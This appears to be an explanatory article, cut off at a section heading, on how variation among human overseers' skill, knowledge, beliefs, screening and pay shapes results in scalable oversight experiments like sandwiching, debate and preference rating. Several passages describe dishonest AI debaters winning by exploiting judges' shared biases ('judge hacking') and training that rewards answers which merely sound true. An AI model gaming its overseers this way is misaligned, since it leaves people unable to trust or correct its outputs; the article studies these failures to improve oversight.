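# How differences between human overseers affect scalable oversight experiments

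## What a scalable oversight experiment measures and where the overseer enters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided. An early definition, from 2016, concerned how to train a model well when people can look at only a little of what it does. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead emphasized people's lack of ability, considering systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have since proposed several protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a person gets help and reaches a verdict. The work remains experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

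Developers train language models by having people compare outputs and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training rewards answers that merely sound true. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, note that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from whatever people call the best answer. They add that these verdicts go wrong because people have biases, lack domain knowledge, and cannot work through some questions in the time they have. Each of these failings varies from person to person.

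On the tasks that matter most, nobody knows the answer, so nobody can check whether the protocol produced it. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and the overseer does not. (An overseer is anyone who evaluates an AI output, called a "judge" in debate studies and a "rater" in human-feedback studies.) Michael's group hid the text that the questions were about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know. Either way, whether a question tests oversight depends on what the particular overseer already knows. For example, a question about whether supersonic airliners ever flew tests oversight only if the overseer has never heard of Concorde.

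### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, a test design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts supervise a model, and specialists supply the answers used for scoring. It is called sandwiching because the model is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the specialists.

In an experiment on medical advice, for example, an overseer with no medical training sees a health question and the model's reply. They can rephrase the question, ask for reasons, or ask it twenty times and keep only the advice that stays the same, but they may not consult a clinician or a medical text. Once they are satisfied, clinicians who have not been involved until then grade the result. In the full version of the design, the non-experts try to train or prompt the model to give good advice on its own, and the clinicians then grade the model's behaviour. Many experiments simplify this by using questions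 with an existing answer key, so they don't need live specialists.

The design works only if the non-experts lack something the model can supply. On each of two tasks, Bowman's team excluded one participant in five because that person, working alone, had beaten the model.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. It is based on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, and that a debater who wants to win therefore does best by telling the truth.

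In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge sees a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but never the story. The debaters have the full text. On each turn a debater writes up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software marks as genuine. The judge can put questions to both sides, states a probability for each answer on every turn, and decides when to stop. The judge's score is

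S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping at once on 50/50 scores −1. A judge who ends at 99% on the right answer scores about −0.01 before the charge for length. Over many debates the rule pays best for reporting what one really believes.

One of these debates was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and could quote Pashkov telling them that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge began at 50/50 and moved to 30/70 against A, wrongly complaining that A's evidence never mentioned arms. On the next turn, the judge conceded the mistake,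 moved to 60/40 for A, and asked how the Cubans had been framed. A responded with a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99/1 for A.

Consultancy is the baseline in which one adviser argues for one answer. In most studies that answer is assigned and is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human-feedback training, with a single unreliable source and no opponent to expose it. The consultant gets twice the space of a debater, and the judge's task and scoring stay the same. On the *Cool War* question, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer relied on the same "disturbance" line. The judge repeatedly asked for evidence on Pashkov's motives, and once asked what a supporter of the other answer would cite. The judge gave up after eleven speeches, with a final judgment of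 40/60 that favored the wrong answer.

The second session had a different judge as well as a different protocol, because the study let each participant judge only one question per story. The missing opponent therefore may not explain the difference. The transcripts are also hand-picked illustrations, and they don't show how the first judge would have done with the consultant.

### A pairwise preference judgement

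Human-feedback studies give the rater a smaller task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the rater sees a Reddit post, such as a young man's request for tips before a date at the beach, and two short summaries of it. The rater's only task in each trial is to pick the better summary.

The choices then train a reward model, which is a model that predicts what raters will prefer. It gives each output a number r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 is

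P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with a high r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the recorded preferences as noisy measurements of each output's underlying strength. The standard formula has no term for the rater. If half the raters always favour the longer summary and half the shorter, the best fit is r₁ = r₂, the same result as if every rater had been indifferent.

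There is no answer key here, so any score a rater receives measures agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with the researchers on their team 77% of the time, and that those researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. More recent collections use more elaborate procedures but still rely on agreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair of responses on a six-step scale and justify the rating in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the item if even those were far apart. This procedure can't distinguish a lone dissenter who has spotted a real error from a careless rater.

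### Protocol gain

Where an answer key exists, the usual headline result is a protocol gain: the accuracy under a protocol minus the accuracy under a stated baseline. Written out with everything it depends on,

gain(protocol, baseline, pool) = accuracy(protocol, pool) − accuracy(baseline, pool)

where the overseer pool is the population from which the study draws its overseers. Published gains usually name the protocol, often name the baseline, and leave the pool to the methods section.

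Gains in judge accuracy are measured against different baselines, so a 10-point gain in one experiment may not be equivalent to a 10-point gain in another. Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for debate between people and 74% for consultancy, a gain of 10 points. Carro and colleagues compared judges' accuracy after a debate with the same judges' accuracy before it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and a judge who sees only the answer.

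The choice of overseers affects both their accuracy before assistance and their accuracy after it, and the measured gain is the difference between the two. In the Carro experiments, debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy by about 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose about 5.5 points, from 84.9% to 90.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell about 6 points, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of this contrast comes from the experimental design. The researchers arranged for roughly half the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, while a judge who starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points. Who the overseers are and what they believe at the start therefore determine how much they can improve.

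The same thing can happen between two groups of people. Suppose that debate raises novices' scores from 50% to 70%, while informed judges score 90% with or without it. With identical debates, the average gain would be 10 points in a pool with equal numbers of each and 16 points in a pool that is four-fifths novices.

A judge's trust in the consultant instead affects the consultancy baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, because the consultant is wrong half the time. A judge who agrees with the consultant nine times in ten regardless of the argument also scores 50%, and Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the AI judge in one well-known study in roughly this way. Such judges lower the consultancy score and make debate look better by comparison, even if they judge debates no better than anyone else. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that consultancy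 can itself induce excessive trust in an automated adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that several experiments found debate more accurate than consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge who always believed it would score 90%.

### Four ways in which overseers differ

The *Cool War* debate is enough to separate four kinds of difference that studies often run together under "judge quality".

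Skill is the ability to tell correct from incorrect answers. The judge reached 99% by noticing that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested any of A's evidence. A judge who missed the order of events would have had little basis for ranking the two sets of genuine quotations.

Domain knowledge is what the overseer already knows about the subject. Debater B reminded the judge of Russia's part in the Cuban missile crisis. A judge who knows the period well has good reason to find a Soviet–Cuban plot against the Americans plausible, but on this item that knowledge leads toward the wrong answer. Another reason Irving and Askell separate knowledge from judging ability is that expertise often fails to carry over from one domain to another, while the ability to weigh arguments might carry over.

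Prior belief is the overseer's opinion on the item before the protocol begins. This judge had none and started at 50/50. Another judge, who got the same question with AI debaters, started at 60/40 because answer A seemed "more like a government tactic". The hunch happened to be right. Such hunches stay weak when the stories are invented: in the Michael data, judges started between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They can be strong on public controversies, which is why Rahman and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited people with mainstream and with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

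Disposition covers an overseer's tendencies apart from skill, such as trusting the model, keeping a first opinion or reporting high confidence. At 30/70, the *Cool War* judge kept the debate going, admitted an error and changed sides. A judge inclined to stick with a first impression would have ended the same debate with the wrong answer. A judge who followed the evidence equally well but reported 80% confidence instead of 99% would have been just as accurate but scored −0.32 instead of −0.01, before the length penalty.

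One trial cannot show that any of this is lasting. The judge explained the early misreading with "not sure where I was mentally last week", which sounds like a lapse rather than a trait. Between-overseer variance is only the variation that comes from lasting differences between people, so measuring it takes several judgements from each person.

### What "uncontrolled" means

A difference between overseers is uncontrolled when the researchers do not hold it fixed, balance it across conditions by design, or measure it and use the measurement in the analysis. A study can control one difference but not another. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories, which held domain knowledge and prior belief nearly constant, but they did nothing to control disposition. Carro and colleagues measured prior belief directly, but each of their participants judged only one debate, so nobody can estimate a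 participant's lasting skill from the results.

Random assignment is the standard protection. It keeps either protocol from getting systematically better overseers, so the difference in accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the average effect for the overseers in the sample. The estimate from a single study can still be far from the true effect. For example, suppose four judges would score 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% under any protocol, so the true effect is zero, and two are randomly assigned to each condition. A third of the possible splits put the two strongest judges together and produce a 30-point difference, in one direction or the other. Another third produce a 10-point difference, and the rest produce none. These errors average to zero over all the splits, but a study uses only one of them. Recruiting more judges would reduce the expected size of the error, but giving the same four more questions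 would not.

Randomisation also doesn't show how the effect varies between people. In the pool of half novices and half informed judges, a perfectly run experiment finds an average gain of 10 points, even though no one in the pool gains 10. And because randomisation only distributes the people whom the researchers recruited, it doesn't ensure that the result holds for a pool with a different mixture.

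Without random assignment, the estimate can be wrong on average even for the sample itself. The Michael experiment began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and its participants changed over those months. The researchers disclosed this and refitted the comparison with a fixed term for each judge's skill. Debate's advantage remained narrowly significant (p = 0.049). But a fixed term does not account for improvement with practice, and participants already had plenty of experience with debates while they were still learning to handle consultants, which probably favoured debate to some degree.

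This weakness is greater in comparisons between studies. Human judges of debates reached 84% accuracy in the Michael experiment and 57.6% in the Carro one. The Michael experiment had 19 judges, twelve of them from a university debate team, who questioned human debaters about short stories for as long as they liked. The Carro experiment used non-experts who read fixed three-turn exchanges between AI debaters about real technology. Judges were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the 26-point gap could come from differences in the judges, the questions, the debaters or the format, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the two accuracy figures.

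## What theory predicts when overseers differ

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell guess that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they could never have come up with, and can check it for consistency and against facts they know. They may start out biased, as long as they adjust when a debater points the bias out. A weak judge accepts whatever supports an existing prejudice, or won't listen to reasons why a piece of evidence is wrong. Debaters can then win by appealing to the prejudice, and the verdict may be worse than if the judge had answered alone. If they are right, debate should work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

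Suppose half of a pool gains 20 points from debate and the other half loses 10. The average gain is 5 points, which again describes nobody in the pool. Here, though, the mixture of judges can also change the sign of the result. If a fraction s of the judges are strong, then

average gain = 20s − 10(1 − s) = 30s − 10

If three-quarters of the judges in a study are strong, the measured gain from debate would be 12.5 points. If one-third are strong, there would be no measured effect, and if one-quarter are strong, debate would appear to do harm.

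This and the ceiling effect, in which the judges who start out most accurate have the least to gain, can both hold, because the ceiling effect depends on already knowing the answer and the amplifier depends on weighing arguments well. An experiment that sorts judges by their accuracy before the debate doesn't separate these two abilities, so it could find no relation between ability and gain even if both effects are real.

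Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition" and add that the region between success and failure could be very wide. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. This last possibility would cause experimenters the most trouble, because a judge who passes a screening test on one topic might be below the threshold on the next. Irving and Askell also didn't know whether most people are above or below the threshold.

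The protocol probably matters here too. In one of their informal debates, about computational complexity, a layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the same person could be a weak judge under one protocol and an adequate one under another.

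### Finding better judges

The hopeful version of the conjecture is that researchers could find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters. These were amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who for years predicted world events better than many professionals. Part of their advantage came from methods that other people can learn. Brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later.

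Judges of debate are harder to grade than forecasters, whose predictions eventually turn out right or wrong. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time, or of known experts. But comparison with other judges favours people who share their mistakes. Experts aren't a safe default either, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Testing judges on questions with known answers is useful only if their skill carries over to other domains.

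Developers might also struggle to find enough good judges. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced system would take thousands or tens of thousands of people. If only one person in fifty is above the threshold, a developer would have to screen about half a million people to find ten thousand good judges.

### An oracle that is wrong on a small fraction of questions

Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents a more recent model, which drops the distinction between strong and weak judges and is about how much error a protocol can have and still work. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* had listed good human input among the conditions for debate to produce the right training signal. Irving's post covers the case where that input is less good.

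The model treats the human as an oracle H, which a procedure can consult but not look inside. For each question x, H returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution. The full procedure works through a large tree of sub-questions and consults the human at the ends of the branches. This would take far too long, so debate is used to skip most of the tree. Repeating a question averages out the human's random errors, but if the human is wrong every time, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

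Using a single H to represent everyone hides whether errors come from differences between people or from inconsistency within each person. Suppose that on one question 60% of people are always right and 40% are always wrong, while on another each person is right 60% of the time. If every query goes to a random member of the pool, H is the same for both questions. But asking one person a hundred times would probably settle the second question, whereas on the first, someone among the 40% would give the wrong answer every time. A study that relies on a few judges can therefore turn disagreement between people into systematic error.

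Irving's assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. To make a debate robust to these errors, he gives one debater a special power. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob picks a rule R that marks certain questions, subject to

Pr(R marks x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Whenever the human answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds when the human's answers are wrong on any ε-fraction of questions.

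For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case needs three particular answers to be right, Bob overwrites one of them and wins. If she has twelve arguments, each sufficient alone and resting on different questions, Bob can break only ten and she wins. The drawback is that some true statements lose because the only arguments for them are fragile. A comment on the post gives an extreme case, a debate about whether one particular computer program ever halts. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob might be able to overwrite all of them.

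The distribution μ could be the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them, and the choice matters. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if debaters learn to choose half of their queries from that 1%, the human will be wrong half the time. Irving notes that researchers can always infer the second distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, whereas they may not know the first. With either distribution, researchers still have to assume that errors stay below ε.

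Wei Dai objected in the comments that no experiment can verify ε, because many of the questions have no ground truth to compare the human answers with. Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce better answers, so researchers who know μ could give a sample of questions to teams with more expertise and more time, and count how often the ordinary overseer disagrees. He also suggested setting ε by what the system can tolerate, raising it until useful work starts to break down and then reducing it a bit, though he said this option "isn't amazing".

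The second reply doesn't answer the objection, because a tolerable ε is not evidence of how often overseers err. The first reply is stronger, but estimating ε by comparison with a better-resourced team would miss any errors that the team shares. The estimate would also apply to only one group of overseers. Another group might have a different ε, or the same ε with errors on different questions.

### Majority votes

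When several overseers judge the same questions, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose three overseers are each wrong on 1% of questions. If no two of them are wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong on 1%, which is no better than a single overseer.

Condorcet's jury theorem covers the case where errors are independent. If each of n judges (n odd) is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

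P(n) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With p = 0.6 and three judges, this is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. Seven such judges reach 71.0%, and 101 reach about 98%. Judges who are right 40% of the time get worse together, at 35.2% in threes and 29.0% in sevens. So majority voting really is an amplifier with a threshold, at 50%, whatever the truth about debate.

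In the simple version, every judge is equally skilled. When skill varies, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Deferring to the best judge requires knowing who that is. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, asks whether votes could be weighted using raters' stated confidence, either by discounting a person's less confident choices or by discounting people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The first method could go wrong if some people report high confidence about everything, and the second needs some questions with known answers.

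Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority vote of seven judges is right only 56% of the time, which is worse than one judge. As a panel drawn from one pool grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions that more than half the pool gets right.

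Real judges' accuracy can vary this much from item to item. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), it ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. The last column below treats all the judgements on a story as one item and shows what panels of seven would score if judges erred independently within each story.

| Story | One judge | Majority of seven (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
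| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% | 90% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% | 82% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% | 52% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% | 11% |

The average across stories rises from about 55% to 59%, so the panels would look like an improvement in a study that reported only averages. But on *The Missing Briefcase*, they would reach the wrong verdict much more often.

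Voting adds little when judges share their mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single language model judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. Three independent judges with the single judge's accuracy would have been right about 97% of the time by majority vote. People may be useful additions to such a jury. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of a model, compared with 0.60 between two models. However, people's errors overlapped more with the model's when the model assisted them.

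Panel size can also distort a comparison between protocols. On one of their datasets, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven ratings per question from unassisted people and about three from assisted people. They scored each panel's most common answer, so the larger, unassisted panels did better and assistance appeared to do harm. When they removed the surplus ratings, assistance appeared to help.

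### Judge hacking and juries

Shared errors become more dangerous when debaters train against the judge. Suppose a judge decides 90% of debates correctly but nearly always believes whoever cites a precise statistic. When a dishonest debater happens to cite one and wins, training reinforces the habit, and soon every dishonest speech contains a statistic. The judge hasn't changed, but is now wrong in most of the debates where only the dishonest side cites one. This is judge hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) calls the default outcome of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters.

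According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries could reduce this risk. Suppose one juror is too easily persuaded by statistics, another by long quotations and the third by a confident tone. A debater that exploits only one of these weaknesses loses by two votes to one. It could still learn to combine statistics with quotations, so the diverse jury makes hacking harder but not impossible. If all three jurors are too easily persuaded by statistics, the jury offers no protection, and adding similar jurors doesn't help.

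Overseers are diverse in the relevant sense only if they make different errors. Jurors of different ages and nationalities may all fall for the same argument, while two people who look similar may make different mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human safety researchers also share biases, and that a safety assessment that gets such correlations wrong could be catastrophically flawed even if no single piece of evidence is.

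According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and Witte's group also argue that the crucial test is the worst case among the claims a dishonest debater could reach. Average accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't measure this, since a trained debater would look for cases like *The Missing Briefcase*. The group leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, what kind of diversity helps, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro's team ran the first tests and found that confidence-weighted voting helped human judges but did not significantly help language models.

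Juries can't fix every weakness in human supervision. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. Voting can cancel biases that differ between people, but it does little when no juror can check the work. When jurors disagree about values, a majority vote shows only which view is more common among them.

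UK AISI's agenda lists several open problems about how people use help. One is whether raters rely on assistance too little or too much, given the assistant's accuracy. Another is whether more time to reflect improves judgements enough to make up for collecting fewer of them. The agenda also calls for tests of whether small changes in a protocol's inputs produce large changes in its verdicts, and mentions no earlier work on this with human participants. Replacing one overseer with another of similar ability would be a natural test.

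## How studies recruit and screen their overseers

Researchers describe nearly all of these overseers as non-experts, but the word covers very different people. Michael and colleagues used it for people who had not read the story under debate, most of whom were experienced debaters. Carro and colleagues used it for members of the public with no special background in topics such as nuclear fusion. Bowman and colleagues dropped the participants who turned out to be good at the task. The table shows how six research teams found, prepared and filtered their overseers. *Confirmation bias* has two rows because it contains two studies with different pools.

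| Study | Source | Overseers | Judgements each | Entry criteria | Training | Pay and bonus | Exclusions | Traits measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Surge AI, a data-labelling company | 10 | 200 | left to Surge AI | left to Surge AI; correct answer shown after each question | at least $20 an hour; no accuracy bonus | best unaided performer on each task | unaided accuracy |
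| Michael and colleagues | New York University employees, mostly student debaters | 19 | about 22 (calculated) | a year of competitive debate for the 12 students from the debate team | correct answer shown after each session | hourly, regardless of score; leaderboards | not reported | debating experience |
| *Confirmation bias*, study 1 | Prolific | 192 | 4 | 97% approval; desktop or laptop | tutorial of about 18 minutes | £18.16; possible £6 bonus | under 2 minutes a question on average, or more than 3 comprehension errors; replaced | numeracy, cognitive reflection, logical reasoning |
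| *Confirmation bias*, study 2 | UK freelancers on Upwork | 106, plus 10 without AI help | 48 | satisfactory trial task | written instructions | $17.50 a question; $15 per correct answer in the second wave only | not reported; 3 dropouts in the first wave | medical, legal and constructed-language experience; native-level English |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Prolific, US residents | 68 for consultancy, 51 of them for debate | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | English; mainstream or sceptical COVID-19 beliefs; clear survey answers | written guidelines | about $16 an hour for the survey; judging pay not reported | incomplete or very short sessions | COVID-19 beliefs, politics, demographics, AI experience |
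| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Prolific, 35 countries | 369 | 1 | 100% approval; fluent English; task question | one practice debate with feedback | $4.50, plus $0.50 if correct | 31 of 400 | education, profession, experience of debates and mysteries |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific | 507 | 1 | 95% approval; English as first language | not reported | averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour; some bonuses | about 183 of 690 | prior belief |

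None of these samples has both hundreds of overseers and dozens of judgements from each. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* come closest, with 106 people answering 48 questions.

### What each screening step selects for

Four of the seven samples came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid surveys and experiments. Researchers can restrict a study to people with a high approval rate, the share of their past submissions that other researchers accepted. Rejections are mostly for careless work, so the filter selects for diligence but doesn't exclude careful people who are easily persuaded by bad arguments.

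A very strict cutoff can also favour newcomers to the site. If every submission has a 1% chance of rejection, no matter who makes it, someone with 20 past submissions has an 82% chance of a perfect record, while someone with 500 has less than a 1% chance. The 100% requirement in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* may have had this effect. Nearly everyone in this example would meet the 95% cutoff that Carro and colleagues chose.

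Language requirements affect where overseers come from. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* required only fluent English, and more of its participants lived in Egypt than in the United States. Carro's group required English as a first language, which would have ruled out many of those participants. It isn't clear how much these requirements affect judging. In the second wave of *Confirmation bias*, freelancers with native-level English gave higher probabilities to the correct answers, but this association did not appear in the full sample and could be due to chance.

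Comprehension checks can test whether people understand the task or whether they took in the material. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used both. Before starting, participants had to recognise that their job was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. They had two attempts, and anyone who failed both could not continue and received no pay. After the debate, participants answered a question about the story. For the case of the missing briefcase, they chose between "A briefcase went missing" and three wrong answers, such as a witness writing a confession. Only two of 400 people failed. Someone could pass after reading a sentence or two, so this check removes only people who read almost nothing.

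Most exclusions in that experiment were based on reading speed. The software kept each turn open for at least as long as it would take to read at 600 words a minute, and the researchers later removed 29 people whose estimated speed exceeded 400. The 400-word limit catches people who click as soon as the button appears, but also anyone who really reads that fast. Bowman and colleagues thought one of the two people they dropped was an unusually talented speed-reader, who might have failed this check too. The two-minute minimum in *Confirmation bias* was looser, since participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

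The timing of a check also affects whether it can leave one condition with better judges than another. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people passed the task question before the researchers assigned them a debate, so failures on that question could not create such an imbalance. The reading-speed and story checks came afterwards, when the debate itself could influence who failed. Any imbalance seems to have been small. The researchers planned to assign 320 people to manipulated debates and 80 to unmanipulated ones, and the final sample had 297 and 72, losses of 7% and 10%.

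The first study in *Confirmation bias* has a less obvious version of the problem. Half the participants had two extra arguments to read on every question. If that reading time counted towards the two-minute minimum, hurried participants in that half were more likely to meet the minimum and stay in the sample than those in the other half.

For the second study, freelancers first completed a miniature version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher assessed whether they had been prompt, committed and cooperative. This selects for reliability, which matters when the work lasts several weeks. But the rules allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer delegated the work, so the person who passed the trial did not always do the judging.

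*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has the longest selection process. Of 39,736 eligible people on Prolific, 650 completed a survey about their background and their views on COVID-19. The researchers shortlisted 158 for clear, consistent answers and demographic balance. Further checks on speed and thoroughness reduced these to 68, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical. Sceptics had to believe that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. People who hold only some of these views probably fitted neither group, so the sample represents two ends of opinion and may leave out many people in between. Only about one in ten survey respondents got through, so the sample also favours people who write clear, thorough answers.

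Carro's group balanced beliefs after collecting the data, by removing judges at random from whichever side was larger. Random removal does not favour skilled or unskilled judges within a side. Even after this, 60% of the consultancy judges had started with the correct general belief, compared with 51% of the judges in the main debate condition.

### Training and pay

Bowman et al. and Michael et al. both showed overseers the correct answer after every question. This gave them a chance to learn which strategies work, a chance that overseers outside an experiment would not have. The feedback seems to have made little difference in Bowman et al.'s experiment, where accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

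Michael's judges had other advantages. All also served as debaters, so they knew from experience how someone defends a false answer. Six were on the research team and knew what the experiment was testing.

Other teams gave their participants much less preparation. The tutorial in the first *Confirmation bias* study included strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking the model about each answer separately. Participants in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* judged one four-turn practice debate and then read an explanation of the correct verdict.

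Bonuses for accuracy ranged from nothing to hundreds of dollars. The detective-story experiment paid $0.50 for a correct verdict, after the researchers halved the planned bonus to save money. *Confirmation bias* paid its second wave of freelancers $15 for each correct answer, nearly doubling the pay for that question. In the first wave, which had no such bonus, people given AI-written research guidelines did worse than those without them. This difference disappeared in the second wave. The bonus may be the reason, but the researchers changed the instructions at the same time, and the second wave had only 39 people.

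Pay can also differ between the conditions of one experiment. Carro and colleagues report paying judges an average of £16.93 an hour in the main debate condition and £11.48 in consultancy. They adjusted the rates as they learned how long the tasks took. The higher pay may have given debate judges more reason to try hard, but if the averages reflect time actually spent, those judges may just have finished faster.

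### How screening changes the range of skill

Screening for anything related to skill raises the average skill of a pool and usually narrows its spread. Suppose accuracy among the people on a platform is normally distributed, with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers kept the top-scoring half on a test that measured skill perfectly, the mean would rise to 73% and the standard deviation would fall to 6 points. With a more realistic test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with skill, the mean would rise to 69% and the standard deviation would fall to about 9 points.

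The first study in *Confirmation bias* gave its participants four reasoning tests. Numeracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the main task, with a correlation of 0.25, and two of the tests had no significant relation to accuracy. But each person answered only four questions, so accuracy was a noisy measure, and the correlation between numeracy and lasting skill is probably higher than 0.25.

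A narrow pool makes overseers look more interchangeable than they are in the wider population. It can also hide the ability threshold that Irving and Askell proposed. If screening removes everyone below that threshold, researchers will find that debate works and see no sign that it could fail with overseers below it.

### Dropping people because of their results

Screening judges on the same accuracy that a study reports also inflates that accuracy, even when everyone is equally skilled. Suppose a large number of judges each answer ten questions, with a 60% chance of getting each one right. About one judge in six will get fewer than five right by bad luck. If the researchers drop these people as poor performers, the remaining judges will have an average accuracy of 65%. On ten new questions, they would average about 60% again. A separate qualifying test avoids this inflation, because good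 luck on the test doesn't carry over into the experiment.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two high-scoring participants. Working alone, these two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the timed reading questions, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. With 100 questions each, luck cannot explain gaps of this size. The exclusions lowered the unaided averages, which would otherwise have been about 63% and 57%.

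How excluding those two people affected the protocol gain depends on how well they did with the model's help. If the help had made no difference to them, including them would have reduced the gain from 18 points to about 15 on the exam questions, and from 28 to about 23 on the reading questions. The exclusion follows from the sandwiching design, but Bowman's team acknowledged that removing strong performers makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. The published gain is an estimate for people who need the help, so a company that hired from the same supplier without this filter should expect a smaller gain.

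In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, all 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, using performance measures that favoured thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. Debate therefore had a more select group of judges than consultancy did. Judges' initial answers were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies, so the chosen group was not much better informed. But the researchers had selected people for how they engage with arguments, and any advantage from that would appear only once the session began.

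One remedy is to compare the debates with only the consultancies that the same 51 people judged. This works if accuracy played no part in selecting those people. If it did, good luck would have inflated their consultancy scores, making the comparison somewhat unfair to debate.

### Screening raters for human-feedback training

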